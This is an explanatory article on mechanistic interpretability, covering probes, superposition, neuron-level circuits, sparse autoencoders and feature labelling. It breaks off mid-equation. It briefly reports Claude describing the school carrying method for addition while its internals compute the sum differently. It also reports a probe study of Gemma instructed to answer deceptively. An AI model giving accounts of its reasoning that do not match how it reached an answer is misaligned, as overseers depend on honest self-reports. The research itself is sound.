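# Explaining neural network decisions through internal features and circuits, and how far the methods scale to large models

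## What does it mean to explain a network's decision from the inside?

A neural network computes an output from an input by doing arithmetic with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights. Developers choose the data and design the training procedure that automatically sets the weights, but they do not write the rules the trained network follows, and they usually do not know them. Interpretability research tries to find out what a network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Mechanistic interpretability, one branch of this field, does so by studying the network's internal computations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require such work to both examine the network's internals and intervene on them, so that it can support claims about cause and effect. Most of this research now concerns large language models, which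 predict how a text continues, although several of its basic ideas come from work on image models.

A standard example uses the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" as a prompt, or input text. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, completes it with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses this prompt as its introductory case, and other groups have since studied it in open models, whose weights anyone can download. We can't tell from the correct answer alone how the model reached it. The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it may have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin during training.

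One way to explain the answer is input attribution, which gives each word of the input a score for its influence on the output. A common recipe is

$$\text{score}_i = x^{(i)} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x^{(i)}}$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the list of numbers that represents word $i$, $y$ is the quantity to explain, and the fraction is the gradient, the rate at which $y$ changes when those numbers change slightly. The quantity $y$ can be the model's score for "Austin". It can also be a value somewhere inside the network, as it is for Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, who built an automatic system for describing internal steps. On the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" and "capital" would presumably score high. A high score for "Dallas" is compatible with both routes to the answer, however, since both start from that word. Attribution methods also disagree with one another: Barez and colleagues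 note that two of them can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

Another way to explain a decision is to ask the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case where the model's explanation is wrong. Claude adds 36 and 59 correctly and, when asked how, describes the method taught in school, carrying the 1. Inside the network, the researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and one that computes the last digit exactly. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic without such help. So if Claude reported that it had gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, the report would be weak evidence of how it reached its answer, even if it happened to be right.

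Explaining a network's decision from the inside means identifying the intermediate steps that lead to it and testing whether they affect the output. Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the model's internal representation of Texas and activated that of California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still named Dallas.

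### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers, and each vector has 2,560 numbers. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 340 vectors, or about 870,000 numbers, not counting anything computed within a layer. An activation is any number or list of numbers that a part of the network computes for a given input. Activations change from prompt to prompt, while the network's weights stay the same.

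The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds to it through two kinds of components, attention heads and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their information. The last token of the prompt, "is", can therefore receive information from "Dallas", but not the reverse, because no position has access to later ones. MLP blocks work on each position separately. A block multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (for example, replacing negative numbers with zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each number this function produces is the activation of one neuron.

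If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, the whole layer amounts to two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The final vector is therefore the initial one plus everything that the attention heads and MLP blocks have added. This makes it feasible to ask how much a given component contributed to an answer. (The formula omits some rescaling steps, which researchers usually treat as fixed for a given input.) The contributions are not independent, though, because what a late layer adds depends on what earlier layers have already put into the stream.

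After the last layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each product is a logit, the score of one candidate for the next token, and a final function converts the logits into probabilities. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Gemma-3-4B-it gives "Austin" a probability of 92% on the Dallas prompt.

### Features, circuits and probes

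A list of 2,560 numbers doesn't explain a network's decision unless we know what the numbers represent. A feature is a property of the input, or of the upcoming output, that the network represents internally. In the simplest case, one neuron corresponds to one feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. The same network has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons that respond to several different features are called polysemantic, and they may arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers therefore often look for features as directions, which are particular combinations of many activations, and use single neurons only where one neuron corresponds to one feature.

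The term "feature" has no settled definition. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict the presence of a concept and causally affect the related behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues admit that their own notion "remains fuzzy". Researchers also use the word for the learned unit with which they try to capture a feature in the first sense, and the unit may capture it badly.

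A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that produces a behaviour. In the Dallas case, the circuit includes features for Dallas, Texas, the notion of a capital and the output "Austin". A circuit leaves out any of the network's computation that the researcher judges irrelevant to the output.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one chosen property from activations. To build a probe for verb tense, a researcher runs past-tense and present-tense sentences through a model, records the activations and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about tense. But there is now a good deal of evidence that the model may not use that information.

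Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with small language networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of the networks only on examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified tense in these networks with 78–83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This was within two percentage points of the accuracy for networks trained on ordinary mixed examples. Much of the information about tense came from the word vectors that training started with. When training started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%, still above chance.

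More recently, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a probe's signal affect the model's answers. The study used a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers split the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked them by how closely each one aligned with the probe, then by how strongly a small change in it would shift the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6%, and removing random features reversed 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and measured the effect on the other half,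 the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%, so the features that ranked high only for the probe also had some influence on the model.

Activations can also influence a network's answer when a probe can barely read that answer from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in the middle layers of image transformers that count objects, at the objects' positions. In the final layer, a probe reads the count accurately from the same positions, but the activations there no longer influence the answer.

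The Dallas prompt provides a very clear case. Zahedi and colleagues read Gemma's residual stream with a lens, a fixed map that turns an activation into a ranked list of words. "Texas" was among the top five words at the token "Dallas" from layer 6, and at the final token "is" from layer 23. The researchers then replaced the state with another one, at one position at a time, for 40 pairs of American cities. At the city token, the best layer for the edit gave the new state's capital in 92% of cases. At the final token, no layer gave it in more than 8%. For Dallas itself, the edit at the final token made the model answer "California", so this second copy of the state was not inert. It could push the model towards naming a state, but the model did not work out the capital from it. (Some caution is in order here, since a failed edit proves less than a successful one. The lens relies on averages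 over many texts and may miss the form in which a particular position holds the information.)

### One decision or a whole behaviour

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two questions that have driven research on large networks. Local explanations address why a model made a particular decision, while global explanations address how it solves a general class of problems. Someone refused a loan needs a local explanation, but an engineer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs a global one.

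Lindsey and colleagues' account of the Dallas prompt is strictly local. Their method holds fixed the attention patterns from that prompt and the part of the activations it cannot explain, both of which would be different for another prompt. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

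For a global explanation, researchers typically assemble a set of prompts that require the same ability and look for a small group of components that can reproduce the model's performance on the whole set. This gives a more general result, but the set may mix prompts that the model handles differently. Zahedi and colleagues found signs of this among questions about capitals. In 92% of cases involving American cities, the state became readable at the final token before the capital did, as expected if the model takes two steps. In 77% of cases involving cities elsewhere, the capital was readable at the same layer as the country, or earlier, which looks more like a memorised shortcut. Yet replacing the country at the city token still changed the answer to the new country's capital 98% of the time, which a pure shortcut would not easily explain. The order in which words become readable apparently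 does not reliably indicate the order of the computation.

These results also cover only the questions that Gemma answered correctly, 55 out of 97. In most of its errors, Gemma gave the intermediate answer, such as "Florida" when asked about Tampa or "Switzerland" when asked about Zurich. These errors are consistent with a two-step process that stops after the first step, but nobody has traced them.

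### The four steps of mechanistic work

Most mechanistic studies, whether local or global, follow a similar procedure. Sharkey and colleagues describe it in three steps, which become four if one separates the description of the parts from the study of their interaction:

1. Split the network into parts, such as neurons, attention heads or extracted features.
2. Describe each part: what makes it active, and what it does to the output.
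3. Find how the parts interact.
4. Test the description, and return to an earlier step if it fails.

The curve detectors of Olah and colleagues illustrate the procedure. The parts were single neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. The researchers described them by collecting the images that activated them most, and found that each neuron responded to curves of one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. To see how the parts interacted, they examined the weights and found that the neurons took input from simpler line and curve detectors in the layer before, and that later neurons for circles and spirals took input from them. To test this account, they drew artificial curves and rotated real images. As the orientation changed, one detector stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation became active. They also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, based on their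 understanding of how it worked, and largely reproduced the behaviour of the original.

Software can now do part of this work for language models. Arora and colleagues applied their system to questions like the Dallas one in the open model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The system selected the neurons that contributed most to the leading candidate answers, grouped those with similar causes and effects, and had a language model write a description of each group. A second model then tried to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. This process replicated an analysis that people had earlier done by hand. A good prediction shows that the description fits the group, but researchers still have to change the group's activations and observe the output to show that the group causes the answer.

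Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, starting with a concept and searching the network for parts that correspond to it, for example with probes. This approach can find only what the researcher has thought to look for.

Many of the field's terms come from vision because the modern work began with the success of deep image classifiers, although researchers were already studying how networks represent concepts in the 1980s. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed that the early layers of one such classifier detected edges and the deeper layers more complex patterns. A year later Andrej Karpathy and colleagues found neurons in text-processing networks that tracked quotation marks and brackets. Probes were widely used between 2016 and 2019. In March 2020 *Zoom In* proposed three claims, which it called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect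 them into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. Researchers then found circuits in transformers for continuing repeated patterns in 2022 and for choosing the right name in a sentence in 2023. By mid-2024 they could extract features from models with billions of weights, and in March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues published their traces of individual answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

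## Are single neurons readable, or must features be extracted first?

A curve detector in InceptionV1 is a single neuron with one function, so researchers can study it directly. Another neuron in the same network responds to both cats and cars, which makes it harder to use in an explanation. If it contributes strongly to a label, its activation doesn't reveal whether the network has detected a cat or a car. For several years most researchers believed that language models consist largely of such polysemantic neurons, and that features had to be extracted before anyone could trace a circuit. In 2026 several groups challenged this belief.

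### How a network could represent more features than it has neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. A language model could benefit from representing a huge number of properties, most of which are absent from almost any given text. According to the hypothesis, the network uses this sparsity to represent more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which causes some interference between them.

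The standard small example has five features and only two dimensions, that is, two numbers in which to record them. The network gives each feature a direction and spaces the five evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. To record a feature, it adds an arrow of length 1 in that feature's direction. To check for a feature later, it measures how far the total extends in that direction:

$$h = \sum_i x_i w_i, \qquad r_j = w_j \cdot h$$

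where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $x_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and $r_j$ is the readout for feature $j$. The table gives the readouts in three cases.

| Features present | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | $r_4$ | $r_5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

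When only feature 1 is present, the readouts of its two neighbours are 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. The network can remove this interference with a threshold, by subtracting 0.31 from every readout and replacing negative results with zero, which leaves only feature 1. The same threshold works when features 1 and 2 occur together. But when features 1 and 3 occur together, it erases both and leaves a positive readout only for feature 2, which is absent.

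The scheme therefore works only while few features are active at once. If each of the five were active independently in 1% of inputs, two or more would be active together in about one input in a thousand. If each were active in half of the inputs, that share would rise to 81%. Small networks trained on artificial data learn the five-way arrangement when the features are rare enough. When the features are common, the networks represent the two most important ones at right angles and drop the other three.

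Suppose that the two dimensions are two neurons, and that feature 1 happens to lie along the first neuron's axis. That neuron has an activation of 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for features 2 and 5, so it looks polysemantic even though the network keeps the features apart. Which features share the neuron depends only on their positions around the circle, so we can't infer the others from one of them.

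These toy networks store features and recover them, but it is less clear whether a network can also compute with more features than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* re-examines a toy model that seemed to compute 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. The model's unexpectedly good performance came from an unintended mixing of inputs in the training targets, and the advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing. This takes away one example of such computation but doesn't show that it is impossible.

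### The evidence of 2023

Early measurements on language models fitted the hypothesis well. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) studied a very small one-layer transformer. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A human rater scored a sample of neurons from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0, meaning the rater could not suggest any explanation for the neuron's activity.

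In the same year, an OpenAI project automated this work. One language model read texts that activated a neuron and wrote a description, and the researchers then tested how well the description predicted the neuron's activations on other texts. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, gives this figure in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay that argues against the view these results supported. He also co-wrote *Zoom In*, the essay that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

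Low scores like these could mean that individual neurons mix several features, or that the descriptions and tests were too poor to show what the neurons do. In 2023 most researchers concluded that the neurons mixed features and turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features.

### Small circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how many neurons and how many SAE features it takes to reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Some of the sentences put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

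For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank the units by their influence on the choice of verb. They kept the top $k$ as the circuit and tested it on 40 new pairs. In the test they applied mean ablation to everything outside the circuit, which means replacing each unit's activation with its average over many sentences. They then measured $m$, the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong verb, and calculated

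$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where "nothing" means that they had ablated every unit. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model. They also ran the test in reverse, ablating the circuit and keeping the rest. For a good circuit this score, which they call completeness, should be close to 0.

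About 100 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and with about 200, both scores were nearly perfect. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller, even though the researchers let them include the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs. The more important one is that earlier studies used the output of the MLP block, where a matrix has already mixed thousands of neurons together and no later step treats the individual numbers separately. Inside the block, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron by itself, so training has some tendency to align features with neurons. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers in the output. The earlier studies also used a noisy ranking method, and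 replacing it with one that treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed for a given input closed the rest of the gap.

Agreement is an easy grammatical task, though, and a small circuit isn't necessarily readable. Two hundred neurons would give the same scores even if they were polysemantic. Arora and colleagues also tested the connections between neurons, starting with the thousand most influential neurons, and needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

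Their second experiment reveals more about what the neurons mean. They wrote 50 questions like the Dallas one and traced the answers in the chat version of the same model, using neuron descriptions that a language model had already written. For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons, picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, and sorted those by hand into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku using extracted features.

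The researchers then multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of just one "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of the 50 questions.

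So some neurons have a clear role in a real chain of reasoning. But the 23 neurons are a favourable selection, and they leave more than 90% of the circuit undescribed. Even their descriptions are sometimes only approximate. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words that end in "un".

### "Neural networks are already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further and argued that researchers had misread the original evidence for superposition, including the evidence he helped find.

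He now says that the cat-and-car neuron in the image model responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and car fronts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review. The other classic example in *Zoom In* is a circuit in which a car detector feeds into a set of neurons in the next layer that respond mostly to dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought at the time that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But he has found no later neuron that reads the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of the same form.

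Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata blames the network's design, which predates several improvements that help deep layers learn. He retrained it with such improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons of the smaller networks had broader meanings, rather than combining more unrelated features as superposition would predict. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

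For language models his main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They count neuron poles rather than neurons. In most current language models the activation of a neuron is a product of two terms,

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the vector that the MLP block reads, $g$ and $u$ are two lists of weights, and SiLU is a smooth function that keeps large positive numbers and shrinks negative ones towards zero. The activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Since the neuron adds $a$ times a fixed vector to the residual stream, the two signs push the model in opposite directions, and each sign counts as one pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% have two related jobs. About 2–4% are not yet understood. He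 reports similar findings in models with up to trillions of parameters (the weights and other numbers set in training), such as Kimi K3.

He thinks most of the remaining mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and develops others from it during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were an arbitrary pair. If superposition is the cause, the meanings share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, and researchers have to separate them first. If one meaning grew out of another, researchers can understand the neuron as it is, given enough information about its history and connections.

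The percentages depend heavily on what one counts. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so it has one job if only strong activations count and several related jobs if weak ones do too. The count also depends on what qualifies as one meaning, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages are one or two. Tools can also mislead. The software listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". Cammarata says that for strong activations the share of non-arbitrary neurons is closer to 97%, in fairly small samples, and advises against taking any single score too seriously. The figures of 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 can't be read as progress on one scale, because the models, tools and criteria all changed.

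### Tests on current language models

In November 2026 Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a more technical companion to the essay. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

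To rely less on human judgement about what is related, Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's activations by which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had only one group, or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a second model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy. That is a fairly easy test, since random text rarely resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. A harder test replaced the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description. This reversed 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

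Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check. Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, come closer to one in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron promotes the word "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). An automatic description based only on the inputs had missed this. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

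*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the claim that few neurons matter at a time. It repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could read that many neuron descriptions for a single token, even if every description were perfect. In two mixture-of-experts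 models, the neurons looked unusually selective largely because each expert received only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. The clustering check did not include the model Goodfire used.

### What the critics dispute

The essay drew attention well beyond the field, and several prominent researchers objected. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called its thesis little more than a hunch, which in his view leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Potts doesn't oppose studying neurons as such, and Arora and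 colleagues thank him for comments on their paper. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. As IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) summarizes his complaint, the essay uses the word "readable" too broadly.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A short description of a neuron does not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce an answer. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata accepts part of this, saying that some readers have taken his claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

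The narrower question of whether neurons hold related meanings or arbitrary mixtures should be easier to settle. The main difficulty is judging whether meanings are related, since people who look for a link between two things often find one. To help with this, raters could judge pairs of meanings, half of them from the same neuron and half from two neurons picked at random, without knowing which were which. If they saw a link in the random pairs almost as often, the 90% figure would be much weaker evidence. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study of that figure.

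Another test is to retrain the same network from different random weights. If neurons hold arbitrary mixtures, each run should pair up different meanings. If meanings branch off from one another, similar pairs should recur, and checkpoints saved during training should show the second meaning emerging from the first. Cammarata followed some of the least legible neurons while retraining the original InceptionV1 and saw them spread into neighbouring meanings. Seeing the same in randomly chosen neurons of a large language model would be much stronger evidence. Defenders of superposition could look for a later neuron that recovers a feature by combining unrelated neurons, which the car circuit turned out to lack.

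The choice of texts matters for all of these tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that a good explanation should hold in unfamiliar situations, where safety researchers most need it. The post suggests testing neuron descriptions on random strings of words, on prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron with one clear meaning in ordinary text may behave differently on these inputs.

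Even if single neurons clearly proved readable, they would cover only part of the model, because only the MLP blocks have neurons. For example, Zahedi and colleagues found a copy of "Texas" at the token "Dallas" in the residual stream, where no single number has a meaning of its own. Researchers still have to work out which directions in the vector carry meaning there.

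## How are features extracted and named?

Rotating all the vectors in a model's residual stream, and adjusting the weights that read from and write to the stream to match, does not change the model's outputs. A feature can therefore lie along any direction, and researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find the features' directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns a large set of features, called its dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions in those proportions:

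$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the model's activation vector, $z_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, $d_j$ is that feature's direction, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature's activation is either zero or positive. The dictionary usually has many more features than the activation vector has numbers. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 features for vectors of 2,304 numbers from the open model Gemma-2-2B.

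Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

over a large number of activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every unit of feature activation, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The directions normally have a fixed length of 1. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making anything sparser.

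Suppose that the activation is (1.2, 0.9) and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.6). The SAE can reconstruct the activation exactly in two ways:

$$(1.2,\ 0.9) = 1.5 \times (0.8,\ 0.6) = 1.2 \times (1,\ 0) + 0.9 \times (0,\ 1)$$

The penalty is $1.5\lambda$ for a single feature of strength 1.5 and $2.1\lambda$ for two features of strengths 1.2 and 0.9, so it favours the single feature.

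That may not match what the model does. If the model uses the first axis for French and the second for legal language, and computes with each separately, the two-feature description is the right one. A separate feature for French legal text would still lower the SAE's sparsity penalty, provided such text is common enough to justify using one of the dictionary's limited number of features.

The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features that are present, an effect known as shrinkage. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the total loss for a single feature of strength $s$ is $(1.5 - s)^2 + 0.2s$, which is lowest at $s = 1.4$, although $s = 1.5$ would give an exact reconstruction.

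Two popular variants avoid this by changing how the encoder decides which features are active. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, because $k$ fixes the number of active features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and passes any score above it unchanged. The table applies each rule to the same four encoder scores.

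| Rule | Scores 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, −0.4 become |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0 |
| TopK with $k = 2$ | 1.5, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 | 1.5, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK uses the same number of features for every token, even one as simple as a comma. BatchTopK lets the number vary by token and fixes only the average over a batch. JumpReLU also lets the number vary, but it still needs a sparsity penalty and more tuning. According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU has given the best reconstructions for a given number of active features, though better reconstruction has not reliably led to better results in practice.

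### Other ways to split up a network

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is built much like an SAE but has a different target. It reads the vector that enters an MLP block and predicts the vector that comes out:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}} h^{\text{in}} + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad h^{\text{out}} \approx W_{\text{out}}\, z + b_{\text{out}}$$

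where $\sigma$ is one of the rules above. An SAE trained on the block's output might find a feature for Texas, but would not show what in the input made the block produce it. A transcoder feature has one set of weights for the input and another for the output, so researchers can examine both. This makes transcoders useful for tracing a decision, especially the cross-layer version, whose features can also write to later layers. The price is that a transcoder only imitates the block, and it may get similar outputs by different means.

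A crosscoder learns one set of features for several layers. Its encoder adds up contributions from all the layers, and a separate decoder reconstructs each layer's activations. If a feature persists through ten layers, ten SAEs may each learn a copy of it, while a crosscoder can represent it once. Researchers also train crosscoders on activations from two models to find which features the models share.

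Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simpler matrices,

$$W = \sum_c P_c$$

and trains these components to meet two conditions. They must add up to the original weights, and on any given input the model should need only a few of them, so that removing the others barely changes its output. A very simple component has the form $P_c = u_c v_c^{\top}$. It measures how far the activation extends in direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount in direction $u_c$. Each component is thus a small piece of the computation itself, whereas an SAE feature is a piece of the data the network computes with.

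### From a feature to a label

Training gives each feature a direction and an index number, but no name. Researchers name features much as they name neurons, by looking at the texts that activate them most, and they usually have a language model do this.

Korznikov and colleagues followed a standard version of the procedure. They picked 200 random features from each SAE and gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the text passages that activated each feature most strongly. The model wrote a short description of the feature, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model then received the description and 100 new passages. Half of these activated the feature, at various strengths, and the rest were random passages that did not. The second copy classified each passage as activating or not, and its accuracy was the description's score. Random guessing would score 0.50, and the average for one type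 of fully trained SAE was 0.90.

A wrong label can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" scored well under an earlier method, although it is much too broad. It would also score well on the 100 passages, because all 50 activating passages contain "stop". If only one of the 50 random passages does too, the label is right for 99 of the 100. The test would need passages like "the bus stop" to expose the error. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

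They also tried explanations made of token patterns, which take less computation. The method shortens a passage that activates the feature, cutting from the front for as long as the feature stays active, and then checks which remaining tokens it can replace with a wildcard. A computer can check such a pattern against a lot of text, so it is easy to measure how often the pattern matches when the feature is off. But a token pattern cannot express an abstract meaning.

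Even careful researchers can misinterpret a feature when they have only examples to go on. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku and studied how the model adds two numbers. From the texts that activated one feature, they concluded that it represented a sum ending in 5. It was actually active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. They were misled because the next number in those texts ended in 5.

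The researchers could correct the label because addition is a small, closed domain. They ran the model on all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. These plots can distinguish a feature for sums ending in 5, which should respond to 7 + 8, from a "6 + 9" feature, which should not.

The difference matters because the two labels belong to different steps of the computation. Before the threshold, a feature's score for $a + b$ can only be one amount that depends on $a$ plus another that depends on $b$, if the feature reads the two numbers directly. It follows that

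$$s(1,4) + s(2,3) = s(1,3) + s(2,4)$$

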